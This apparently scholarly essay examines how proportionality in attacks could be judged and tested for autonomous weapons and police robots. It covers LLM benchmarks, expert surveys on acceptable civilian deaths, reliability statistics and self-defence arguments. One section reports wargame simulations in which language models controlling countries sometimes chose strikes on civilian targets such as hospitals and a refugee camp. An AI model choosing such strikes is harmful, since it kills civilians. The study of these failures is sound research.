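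Lawyers agree on extreme cases, and writers on proportionality tend to use those as examples, but a program trained only on extreme cases could draw the line anywhere between them. Suppose everyone agrees that killing one civilian to destroy a tank is acceptable and that killing a hundred is excessive. A program that starts refusing at 2 deaths fits both judgements, and so does one that starts refusing at 99. The training method will determine where the line falls, perhaps for reasons unrelated to war, and the program may then give a confident answer about 40 deaths. Engineers could train it to answer "undecided" instead, but then somebody has to supply examples of undecided cases as well.

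Van den Boogaard argues that an autonomous weapon, however well it has learned, must not make operational or strategic decisions without the relevant commander, because military advantage at that level depends partly on strategy and politics. A database of past strikes is unlikely to contain a government's reasons for wanting to spare a particular bridge this week. Zając goes further and warns against machine learning wherever direct instructions would do. He also says that a weapon that learned from examples would only be imitating moral reasoning. This matters to the people it might harm only if the imitation fails, which is most likely in cases unlike any in the training set.

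Learning could still be useful in a smaller role. An army might keep the price tag as a fixed maximum and let a trained model veto attacks within it, for instance when the tank looks abandoned. The model might then wrongly block some attacks, but it couldn't authorise any that the price tag forbids.

### Language models on proportionality

Large language models have made the lack of special training cases seem less important. They are trained on vast amounts of text, including legal writing about war, so anyone can describe a strike to one and get a verdict. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether such verdicts change with the countries involved. In one scenario, the Saudi military drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to hit a single suspected militant, killing 106 Yemeni civilians, including 42 children. A second version swaps the two countries. In the published pair of answers, both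 describe the attack as a severe violation of the law and probably a war crime, but the answer with Yemen as the attacker starts by questioning whether the premise is realistic.

The unchanged verdict is reassuring, but this is an easy case. The scenario mentions that precision weapons or ground troops could have achieved the aim with minimal civilian casualties, so a model could condemn the attack without weighing anything. It also gives the actual number of deaths, not the number the attackers expected. A model that gets this case right might still be unable to judge sensibly whether four deaths are excessive for an attack on a launcher.

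Other tests focus on whether models know and follow the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) scores models' accuracy and refusals on 519 prompts based on the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, including the principle of proportionality. An accuracy score requires a correct answer to each prompt, so this kind of test is better suited to settled rules than to disputed strikes. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests leading commercial models in extreme military scenarios to find blind spots about international law, and is explicitly not intended for use in operations. In 2025, Mavi and colleagues tested whether models would refuse unlawful targeting orders. Drinkall argues that refusing flagrant orders isn't enough, because many real decisions are less clear.

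Drinkall's own study examined what models choose when nobody asks them about the law. It simulated an air war between six unnamed countries, with one language model controlling all of them. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included sending messages, cyber operations and bombing a hospital. For each of three models, Drinkall ran ten simulations set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. "Dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, have both civilian and military functions.

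| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets in only about 1.4% of them. But a low rate doesn't make a single attack, such as the bombing of a refugee camp, any less serious. The difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant, while GPT-4o's rate wasn't clearly different from either. The region had no detectable effect on strikes against civilian targets.

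To measure tolerance for harm, Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of deaths, based on three real attacks on that type. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. By this measure, strikes on these targets averaged 28.4 deaths with LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 with Gemini-2.5. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. A model that seems restrained at first may therefore become less so as a conflict goes on, and a test that uses single questions would miss this change.

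These numbers can't show whether a strike was proportionate, because the study didn't measure the military advantage to be weighed against the harm. The study also gave no score to attacks on military targets, although an attack on a command bunker under a city could kill many civilians. Drinkall presents the scores as a way to compare models, not as forecasts of real deaths. All three models are now fairly old, so the ranking is of little use for judging current ones.

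*The Prompt War* (2025) gives models the same text about a possible military intervention but varies seven facts, including whether civilian deaths in the invaded country will be at least 10,000 or at most 5,000. Comparing the answers shows how much each fact affects the decision, so the method could isolate how a model weighs harm. The experiment is about going to war, but researchers could study a single strike the same way by changing only the number of people in the taxi.

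A person may also share the judgement with software. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a planning team in which a human operator and an AI system together assess the proportionality of an operation that could cut a hospital's data links. The simulation starts with values of 0.50 for the human, 0.40 for the AI and 0.35 for the uncertainty of the surroundings. Trust collapses faster than human oversight can reduce the AI's autonomy, and the proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the mission. When the score isn't positive, the team would have to delay, replan or abort. The 44% comes from assumed numbers, not observations of real officers. The score also depends on how well the team is working, whereas the legal test depends on the expected harm and advantage, which don't change when an officer loses trust in the AI.

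Companies that build such systems generally say that a person will decide. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) lists proportionality among its principles for decision support and states that the human should be the final and sole decision-maker. In one of its scenarios, an assistant helps an operator identify an eligible target through a kind of chat while "implicitly considering" the rules of engagement. If the rules stay implicit, the operator may not know which attacks the assistant has ruled out, or why it classed the rest as acceptable.

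It is also unclear who should choose the limits that a language model applies. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) describe how a contract dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic, which began in February 2026, grew into a confrontation over this question. A commander can read a numerical limit set in advance and find out who set it, but a language model's limit comes partly from training by a company outside the chain of command, and nobody can look it up.

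## Testing a machine's proportionality judgements against human ones

Even if an army can't look up a language model's limit on civilian harm, it can give the model cases and study its answers. It could test Arkin's governor the same way. But someone must first decide which answers pass, and that depends on what the army is testing. Testers can compare an estimate of how many civilians an attack will kill with the number it does kill, but nothing that happens after the attack can show whether it was right to judge those deaths excessive.

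### Checking the damage estimate

A single strike shows very little about how accurate the software's estimates are, because a forecast of 0.6 civilian deaths is compatible with no deaths or with two. Testers have to compare predicted and actual total deaths over many strikes, and check that one collapsed building doesn't account for most of the difference.

Nobody can run this test on real people before buying the weapon, so testers must check its parts separately. They can measure the blast on a firing range. They can also fly the robot's sensors over a town, have the software count the people in each street, and compare its counts with those of somebody on the ground.

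Counting people at sites where nobody fires lets testers check the software's estimates for strikes it would block as well as those it would approve. Combat records contain no outcomes for blocked strikes. Testers should score the strikes that the software would approve separately, because an estimate that is too low is more likely to fall within a limit.

### A judgement with no outcome to check

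Suppose the patrol robot predicts that four people in the taxi will die, fires at the launcher, and kills all four. Its estimate was right, but the death count doesn't show whether four deaths were too many. The law doesn't judge proportionality by the outcome either. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, from the American advocacy institute JINSA, makes the same point.

Testers can check whether a machine's judgements are consistent. If it rejects a strike that would kill four people to destroy an idle launcher, it shouldn't approve one that would kill six. Its verdict shouldn't change when testers swap the names of the countries or present the cases in a different order. These checks would catch real faults, but a machine that allowed 10,000 deaths for any launcher would pass them all, so testers also need a human standard to compare its judgements against.

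### How many deaths for a headquarters

Experts in the law and ethics of war are an obvious source for the human standard. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, in *Unreliable protection* (2020), tested whether such experts agree. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. An earlier report in Hebrew, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019), gives the scenarios and figures in full.

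In both scenarios, country B has invaded country A without justification, and the war is two weeks old. In one, A can bomb B's military headquarters, which would considerably damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can bomb a fairly small air base, one of B's three. Both targets are next to a densely populated area, the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow, and A has no way to gain the same advantage with less harm.

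Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was could then allow the attack only if no civilians would die, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, write down the highest acceptable number of deaths, or say they couldn't give a reasoned answer. Some of them first saw a version in which the attack would kill 30 civilians, so the researchers could check whether that number influenced their answers.

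The table covers only the people who named a number. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

| Target | Group | People who named a number | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 66 | 125 | 50–500 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 99 | 50 | 30–200 |
| Headquarters | Public | 196 | 47.5 | 10–100 |
| Air base | Academics | 69 | 50 | 15–100 |
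| Air base | Officers | 99 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Air base | Public | 160 | 40 | 12–100 |

The groups' medians for the air base were close, but people within each group disagreed widely. Even in the middle half of the academics' answers for the headquarters, the highest number was ten times the lowest. A few very large answers pulled the academics' mean for the headquarters up to 2,027.

Statman and colleagues proposed a rough standard of agreement: the width of the middle half of the answers shouldn't exceed the median. For the headquarters, the academics' width is 3.6 times their median and the officers' is 3.4 times theirs. Splitting the groups by nationality helped, but no subgroup met the standard for the headquarters. The non-American academics came closest, at 1.15, while the American officers were furthest away, at 5.43. The academics' disciplines and the officers' combat experience made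 no real difference. Americans in both expert groups tended to accept more deaths and agreed less with one another. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* highlights the finding that Israeli officers were less tolerant of civilian casualties than American ones.

The experts did understand the principle. Academics and officers tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, but the public did not do so reliably. Members of the public were also much more likely to choose an extreme answer. An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, tested 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killings. Statman and colleagues cite it as further evidence that experts respond to the relevant considerations. But in the newer study, the order in which the academics saw the two targets seems to have affected their answers, though the statistical evidence is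 weak. The researchers found no such effect among the officers.

Only 66 of the 289 academics named a number for the headquarters, so the sample is fairly small. A larger one might change the medians, but people would probably still disagree, given the tenfold spread in these answers.

### Using experts as the standard

Suppose a machine passes if its limit for the headquarters falls within the middle half of the academics' answers. Machines that allow 50 deaths and 500 deaths would both pass. Testers could instead require the median, but the required limit would then depend on which panel they chose, since the academics' median is 125 and the officers' is 50. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the institute that his team had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, but the experts couldn't.

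*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. This approach may help train officers, but it gives testers little to measure in a machine.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scenarios. In a response printed with the Hebrew report, the jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer points out that participants may have had different ideas of how large the military advantage was. They were told that the headquarters has considerable strategic value but not how many lives its destruction would save. An officer who wrote 30 and another who wrote 200 might therefore agree about how many civilian deaths a given advantage justifies. Kremnitzer suggests expressing the advantage in lives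 saved where possible. He also suggests imagining that the enemy is attacking for a similar advantage and our own civilians will die. Testers could give a machine that reversed case too, and its limit on civilian deaths shouldn't change.

Experts are more useful for clear cases. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman say that academics and officers can reliably recognise an attack whose harm is glaringly excessive, and that they also agree when the harm is very small relative to the advantage. Testers could therefore collect cases on which nearly everyone agrees and require the machine to get them right. In disputed cases, they could require it to refuse or call a person, as Haque's rule for doubtful attacks would suggest. About three-quarters of the officers who named a number for the headquarters would have allowed at least 30 deaths, so a lower limit would be less controversial, though this ignores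 the officers who would allow none.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman warn that holding fire in doubtful cases is also morally problematic, because it may leave a country's civilians open to attack. They suggest that states might follow such a policy only when their existence isn't at stake.

The legal scholar Amichai Cohen, also responding to the study, thinks the law should examine what commanders did instead of looking for the right number. That means checking whether they collected the available intelligence, planned to reduce the harm, warned civilians where they could, and investigated afterwards. He notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted people of disproportionate attacks, the attackers had neglected precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. Testers can check precautions directly, for example by putting a dummy behind a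 wall and seeing whether the robot looks there before it fires. But a robot that took every precaution could still use disproportionate force, such as by killing four people to deprive the enemy of some spare parts.

### Arkin's comparison with real soldiers

Experts who fill in a questionnaire are safe and have time to think, unlike many of the soldiers a robot might replace. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a robot doesn't have to be perfectly ethical, only more ethical than human soldiers in comparable circumstances, and that fewer civilians will die if it is.

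His reasons for expecting this are that a robot needn't shoot first to protect itself, can combine information from more sensors than a person can, and feels no fear or anger. It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

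To show how badly soldiers can behave, Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. Among its findings:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
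| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of all the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Another 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances.

These answers are disturbing, but they don't measure unlawful killings. A soldier may say he wouldn't report a comrade and never see a crime, or give all the right answers and still commit one. The mistreatment figure is closer to what Arkin needs, but it combines kicking a person with breaking a door, and it is a proportion of troops rather than of decisions. If the 10% each mistreated someone in one of every thousand encounters, and the others never did, the overall rate would be one in 10,000 encounters. A robot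 that failed in 1% of encounters would have a rate 100 times as high.

These findings also don't show how well anyone judges proportionality. Many of the troops would have had little say in whether to bomb a building, because officers with a staff and a lawyer often make that decision. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which everyone in heavy combat had witnessed atrocities, or had abetted or taken part in the murder of non-combatants. This doesn't measure how often troops murdered non-combatants either, because many men can witness the same murder.

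The survey found that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. This supports the narrower claim that a machine without anger might avoid some abuse, though it could still mistake a taxi for an army vehicle.

The comparison also needs the robot's failure rate in combat, which simulations like Arkin's can't measure. A robot that makes one mistake in a thousand simulated attacks may make many more when it has to find a taxi through smoke. A fairer test would give soldiers and the robot the same recordings from real sensors, after investigators have found out who was there. Even then, the soldiers would probably do better than they would in combat, because they would be sitting safely at a desk.

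*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) proposes instead that an autonomous weapon should match the average performance of human-controlled systems, such as drones. It argues that states would be obliged to use weapons that met this standard. The standard is likely to be higher than Arkin's, because a drone crew with a video feed and time to consult a lawyer will probably do better than a platoon under fire. If the patrol robot replaces a drone crew, it would therefore not be enough to show that it does better than infantry under fire.

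### How many failures to tolerate

Even the best soldiers and drone crews make mistakes. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the number of mistakes people should accept from a robot depends on the same considerations as for bridges and medicines. Engineers don't build every bridge to survive a flood that comes once in 300 years, because the money could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the *tolerance level*, which depends on the value of the product, the cost of making it more reliable, the harm when it fails, and who suffers that harm.

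Who suffers matters a great deal for a weapon, because the civilians near it never agreed to the risk. Let *r*₁ be their risk of being unjustly killed by an all-human force, and *r*₂ their risk from a force that includes robots. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

1. *r*₂ must be lower than *r*₁.
2. *r*₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller regard both conditions as necessary but not sufficient to justify using the robot, which might still, for example, make governments too ready to go to war. If a robot meets both, though, they don't think occasional mistaken attacks on civilians rule out its use. The attacking soldiers gain more, since their risk disappears, but the civilians gain too. They compare the robots to a dam that might burst but leaves the villagers below it less likely to drown than before.

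Simpson and Müller don't think a lower total of deaths is enough to justify a policy. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. The other leaves only 11 but makes the risk five times greater for a million people. They object to the second policy because they think precautions should aim at the safety of each person affected.

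Suppose robots would kill fewer people than soldiers would, but different people. Two villages have 10,000 people each, and an all-human force would unjustly kill 20 in each. Robots would kill two in the eastern village and 28 in the western one, where farmers carry irrigation pipes that look like rocket launchers. Total deaths fall from 40 to 30, so the average risk is lower and the robots seem to meet the first condition. But the risk to each western villager rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 357. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the robots fail, because nobody could justify them to the western villagers by pointing to the lives saved in the east.

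The answer changes if nobody can predict whom the robots' mistakes will affect. If anyone in either village might be carrying a pipe when the robots are there, each person's risk beforehand is lower with the robots, although some of the people who die would have survived with soldiers instead. Testers therefore need to compare the risks for each group they can identify as well as the average risk. They may easily overlook a group, such as people on crutches, until robots have shot some of its members.

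Applying the first condition to proportionality also requires knowing which deaths were unjust. If an attack on a launcher kills four people, somebody has to decide whether the attack was disproportionate before counting those deaths as unjust, and experts disagree about that. Testers can avoid part of this problem by comparing all civilian deaths for the same military results. If robots destroy the same launchers as soldiers would and kill fewer people in every group, they are an improvement however much a launcher is worth, though they may still kill far too many people.

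### Three hundred trials without a failure

Testers need many trials to find out whether a robot exceeds its tolerance level. One wrongful killing doesn't show this, just as one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a malaria drug causes them too often. For example, testers might count it as a failure when the robot approves an attack that everyone on an expert panel considers excessive, and try to show that it fails less than 1% of the time.

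If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a robot that fails exactly 1% of the time, this chance falls below 5% at 299 trials:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If a robot completes about 300 trials without a failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. A robot with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of doing this. The robot that passed could still have a failure rate just under 1%, in which case an army that used it for 10,000 decisions could expect almost 100 failures.

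The number of trials needed rises quickly as the standard gets stricter. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and below 1 in 10,000 about 30,000. If testers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need 473 trials for the 1% standard instead of 299. The 299-trial test also rejects many robots that meet the standard. A robot that fails only 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of passing.

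Independent test cases are hard to produce. Suppose testers write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times with trivial changes, such as the colour of the taxi. If the software responds the same way every time, the 300 runs amount to only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 26%. Writing 300 different situations and getting experts to judge them takes much more work than repeating a simulation overnight.

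The result also applies only to the conditions that the trials represent. Suppose a robot fails in 0.2% of decisions in open country and 5% in streets. If 90% of the trials are in open country, its overall failure rate is 0.68%, which meets the standard. If the army then uses the same robot in a town, where 90% of its decisions are in streets, the rate rises to 4.52%.

Snow or a new type of taxi might raise the robot's failure rate. The enemy might raise it too, because they will look for situations in which the robot fails. Simpson and Müller expect fighters to learn quickly which camouflage and tactics work, and some to use human shields. Testing the robot on a random sample of situations can't show how often it will fail when the enemy chooses situations to defeat it. A software update can also invalidate the test result, because the robot in use is then not quite the one that passed.

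### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers normally consider the weapon's expected use, not every way somebody might misuse it. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure, and they rarely publish the results.

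For an ordinary bomb, reviewers can leave most of the proportionality question to the commander who decides on each attack. They ask whether anyone could use the bomb lawfully and what restrictions it needs. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews lists factors to consider, including the weapon's accuracy and reliability, the area it affects, and whether its users can limit its effects to the target. Measurements can answer most of these questions.

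A weapon that estimates civilian harm and compares it with a limit does part of the commander's job, so the review has to cover that part too. The reviewers would need to know how the estimates compare with actual casualty counts, who set the limit, and what the weapon does when an estimate is uncertain. If the weapon itself assesses whether the harm would be excessive, they would also need to see its results on both clear and disputed cases.

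The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's main directive on autonomous weapons, requires realistic tests. The weapons must work as intended against an enemy who adapts, and must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires legal reviews and further testing after significant changes. But it doesn't set a maximum rate of disproportionate attacks or name a panel whose judgement the software must match. A weapon could therefore pass the tests by reliably meeting its specification, even if the specification allows too many deaths.

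Simpson and Müller want governments to license armed robots only after thorough testing and inspection, as they do with medicines. But a drug regulator is usually independent of the company selling the drug, while a state reviewing a weapon usually wants to use it. A licence could at least state the conditions in which the robot was tested. If the patrol robot had passed only in open country, its owners would have to test it again before sending it into a town.

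## Force used by police and security robots, and the question of self-defence

A robot that passed every test for use in a town at war would still need different rules to patrol the same town in peacetime, because police must also weigh harm to the suspect. An officer who kills a suspect usually has to show that the suspect was about to kill or seriously injure someone. Often the person in danger is the officer, but a robot has no life of its own to defend.

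### The argument from having no life to lose

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, examined this difference in 2016. His paper *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!* is about the ethics of robots that use violent or lethal force on people, and a draft from the same year, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, contains an argument about self-defence. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Police may kill a suspect only to prevent somebody's death or serious injury.
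2. When an officer kills in self-defence, the life that justifies the killing is her own.
3. A robot isn't a person, so an attack on it threatens damage rather than death or injury.
4. An attack that threatens only a robot therefore never justifies killing the attacker.
5. If a police force sends a robot in place of an officer, it can't justify killing the suspect by the danger that the officer would have faced.

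Asaro says that many police uses of force involve a threat to the officer, and self-defence is probably the most common ground for lethal force. Where a robot could go instead of an officer, the argument would therefore rule out many killings that officers can now justify.

Nobody has shown that any robot is conscious, so for now it is safe to assume that an attack can't injure one. A police robot may cost as much as a house, but its price doesn't justify killing an attacker to protect it. Most people would think it wrong to kill a man to stop him from burning down an empty house.

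The claim that only a threat to life can justify killing is less secure as a description of the law. According to Police1, a website for police officers, anyone in Alaska may use deadly force against a threat of death or serious injury to themselves or others, but an officer may also use it to arrest a person she reasonably believes has committed a violent felony. That power does not depend on whether the officer or her robot has a life to lose. In a state with such a rule, the argument is partly a case for changing the law.

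The operators of remote-controlled robots are out of an attacker's reach. A post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva argues that an operator who isn't at the scene feels no pressure to shoot before being shot, which ought to reduce violence.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan had reached a similar view in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a technical report on military robots. They argued that soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, but a robot needs no such plea, so it can and should value civilian lives above its own existence. It would still be allowed to defend human soldiers under attack, and to cause civilian deaths as a side effect of a proportionate attack. The argument restricts an army less than a police force, because soldiers don't need to plead self-defence when they shoot enemy combatants.

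The magazine Reason (2020) discusses the related claim that robots would never shoot out of fear. In its example, a robot approaching Philando Castile's car would not have shot him, as the police officer Jeronimo Yanez did, unless somebody had programmed it to. Reason answers that programming can be bad, and that hard ethical decisions take compassion as well as rules. Engineers could also copy the fear accidentally. If they trained a robot on recordings of officers at work, many of the shootings in them would be by officers trying to save themselves, and the robot might imitate those too.

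### A bat, a hostage and a doorway

Suppose a man with a baseball bat attacks a security robot in an empty car park. The robot may back away, sound an alarm and film him. It may perhaps push the bat aside, since he is liable to some force for wrecking other people's property, but it may not kill him. Whether it may use a stun gun is harder to judge, because stun guns usually do no lasting harm but occasionally someone falls on concrete and dies. Backing away is probably better, because the worst result is the cost of repairing the robot. If a human guard is standing next to the robot and the man turns on her, the robot may defend her as it would anyone else.

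If the robot carries a pistol that the man could take from the wreckage, destroying the robot would endanger other people. The gun should lock when the robot is losing the fight, or the robot should carry no gun, because a security company shouldn't be able to give its robot a reason to kill by arming it.

In another case, a robot is guarding a hostage when her captor puts a knife to her throat. The robot has no life of its own to defend, but it may still use lethal force to defend hers. It can also try things that would be foolish for an officer, such as walking up to the man and letting him stab it. Asaro makes the same point about somebody threatening people with a blunt weapon. A robot might grab the weapon or take the blows before anyone considered violent force. With a hostage, though, the robot's expendability doesn't help it judge which option would get her killed, since walking up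 to the man may frighten him into using the knife and a shot may hit her.

The last case is a robot in a school corridor, blocking the door of a classroom with thirty pupils inside. A gunman starts shooting at the robot, and if he destroys it he will reach the pupils. The robot may use force to protect itself, because doing so protects them. One test is to imagine a steel door in the robot's place. If an officer would be allowed to shoot the gunman to stop him from breaking down that door, the robot may use up to the same force to stop him from destroying it.

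The comparison with a door limits how far police forces could stretch the argument that every patrol robot protects the public, so an attack on any of them is an attack on the public. If a vandal smashes a robot in a quiet park, the park may be only slightly less safe next week. Suppose the loss of the robot adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will die. Killing the vandal would cause a near-certain death to prevent a very small risk, which is hard to justify even though he started it. The international rules for police also normally require an imminent threat, and this one is not imminent.

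### Rules that ask about the individual threat

Those rules are the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990. As Asaro reprints them, officers must try non-violent means first as far as possible, and any force must be in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate objective. They may use firearms against people only for certain purposes:

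- to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury;
- to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life;
- to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent his escape.

Even then, less extreme means must be insufficient, and officers may intentionally kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must normally give a warning first and make sure that anyone they injure gets medical help. Self-defence is the only permitted purpose that does not apply to a robot, since all the others involve danger to somebody else.

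Under American constitutional law, police force must be "objectively reasonable" from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, as the Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). One consideration is whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to the officers or to others. Graham was a diabetic who hurried out of a shop during an insulin reaction, and the police took him for a drunk and injured him. The test is looser than the UN's because a reasonable officer can mistakenly use force that somebody with more time would have avoided.

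Asaro says that American rules at every level fall short of international standards. Some, for instance, allow force merely to make people obey lawful orders, or lethal force against people who run away but pose no significant risk. In his view, an engineer who built a robot to follow such rules exactly would be helping to violate human rights. He thinks engineers should use local rules only where they are stricter than international standards.

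Both standards require a judgement about a particular person at a particular moment. In war a soldier may attack someone because he belongs to the enemy's forces, but belonging to a group never makes a person a lawful target for the police. A man with a knife is a lawful target only because of what he is doing, and he stops being one when he drops the knife. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a study of autonomous weapons outside ordinary combat, describes this as a duty under human-rights law to individuate the use of force. That duty rules out anything like Zając's price tags. A commander can decide days ahead what a working tank will be worth, but a police chief can't decide in advance that robots may shoot armed robbers, because one of the robbers may be surrendering and another may have a toy gun.

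People can still set prohibitions in advance. For example, they can forbid a robot to fire when it is the only thing in danger. The robot can follow this rule without judging anyone's intentions, though it must detect whether anyone else is nearby.

The American test also needs a new standard of comparison, since its current one is an officer on the scene. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor who studies police technology, asks in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions* what "objectively reasonable" force by a robot would look like when the police are far away from the suspect. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* argues that automation undermines the assumption that police have a special skill to which judges should defer. Courts also make allowances for officers who have a split second to save themselves. That allowance applies less to someone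 operating a robot from a van, and the suspect's lawyer could fairly ask why the operator didn't wait.

### Asaro on recognising a threat

Asaro argues that machines should never be allowed to decide to use force on people. Lawful force requires an officer to recognise a threat, and Asaro breaks that recognition into tasks he thought would be nearly impossible for robots in the foreseeable future.

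One difficulty is recognising a weapon, since almost any object can be one. Police have shot people holding toy guns, in one case in the toy section of a Wal-Mart. A robot would have to treat a crutch as a weapon only when somebody was using it as one.

A police or security robot would also have to recognise an intention to do harm. At the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King, defence experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of King's ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Engineers who want a robot to recognise threats must choose a theory of what gestures mean, and they could choose the one those experts used. Some people also don't react as officers expect, and police have shot deaf people who did not follow spoken orders.

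Asaro thinks proportionality is harder for police than for soldiers. Killing an enemy combatant can be a military objective, but killing a suspect is never an objective of law enforcement, so a police robot would also have to weigh the suspect's rights. It must also detect when a suspect surrenders. A suspect may fake a surrender, but the robot has to give every suspect a chance to surrender genuinely.

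A robot could learn to predict physical events well, such as where a swung hammer will land. But Asaro points out that the same ability would let it find ways to block the hammer or move the victim, so shooting could rarely be justified as necessary. People are harder to predict, and acting on a prediction can make it come true. If a robot raises its weapon because it predicts that a man will turn violent, the weapon may provoke him to violence.

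Language models now describe pictures and follow speech far better than the systems of 2016. This doesn't show that they would recognise a frightened deaf man, but it weakens Asaro's claim about what robots could do in the foreseeable future. Asaro also says that a probability about how people like this man behave isn't knowledge of what he will do. That is true, but it applies to officers too, and Asaro admits that nobody knows how often they judge a threat correctly. His more durable reason is that a wrong decision to shoot can't be reversed, whereas a driver caught by a speed camera can still explain to a court why she was speeding.

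The difficulty of reading a suspect's intentions matters less when the robot is alone with him. The argument about self-defence implies that the robot may not kill him even if he attacks it, so it doesn't need to predict whether he will. The difficulty remains in full when he is holding a hostage, which is also when the robot has the least time to assess his intentions.

### Heyns on human rights

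Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings as a special rapporteur, called on states to bring their laws on police force into line with international standards in his 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He also called on the Human Rights Council, which received the report, to stay involved with autonomous weapons. That October, according to Common Dreams (2014), he told the General Assembly that people should ask whether remote-controlled weapons are as readily lawful in policing as in armed conflict.

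Heyns has also argued that fully autonomous weapons are a greater concern in policing than in war, because police officers, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect. An officer may have to kill a suspect, but she must still warn him, give him a chance to surrender and get him medical help. A weapon that an army could lawfully use against the same person might not allow for any of these.

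Heyns's other concerns apply even when a person controls the robot. If officers are less personally involved in using force, it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. He also warned about the label "less lethal", which covers weapons such as rubber bullets and tear gas. Such weapons have killed people, and officials who rely on the label may fail to check whether the force was more than the situation required. Heyns also objects to autonomous killing on grounds of dignity, but these concerns do not depend on that objection.

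### The Dallas robot and the case for remote control

In July 2016, Micah Johnson fought a 45-minute gun battle with the police in Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine other people, two of them civilians, according to *Autonomous Platforms in U.S. Law Enforcement* (2018). A little over two hours later, the police sent a robot carrying C4 explosive into the garage where he was and detonated the C4, killing him. InformationWeek's *Killer Robot Use In Dallas Raises Ethical Questions* reports that a person controlled the robot manually. The police chief, David Brown, justified the bomb as a last resort after a long standoff had turned into a shootout. The New Republic's *Are we entering the era of killer police robots?* calls this the first known case in which American police killed someone with a robot.

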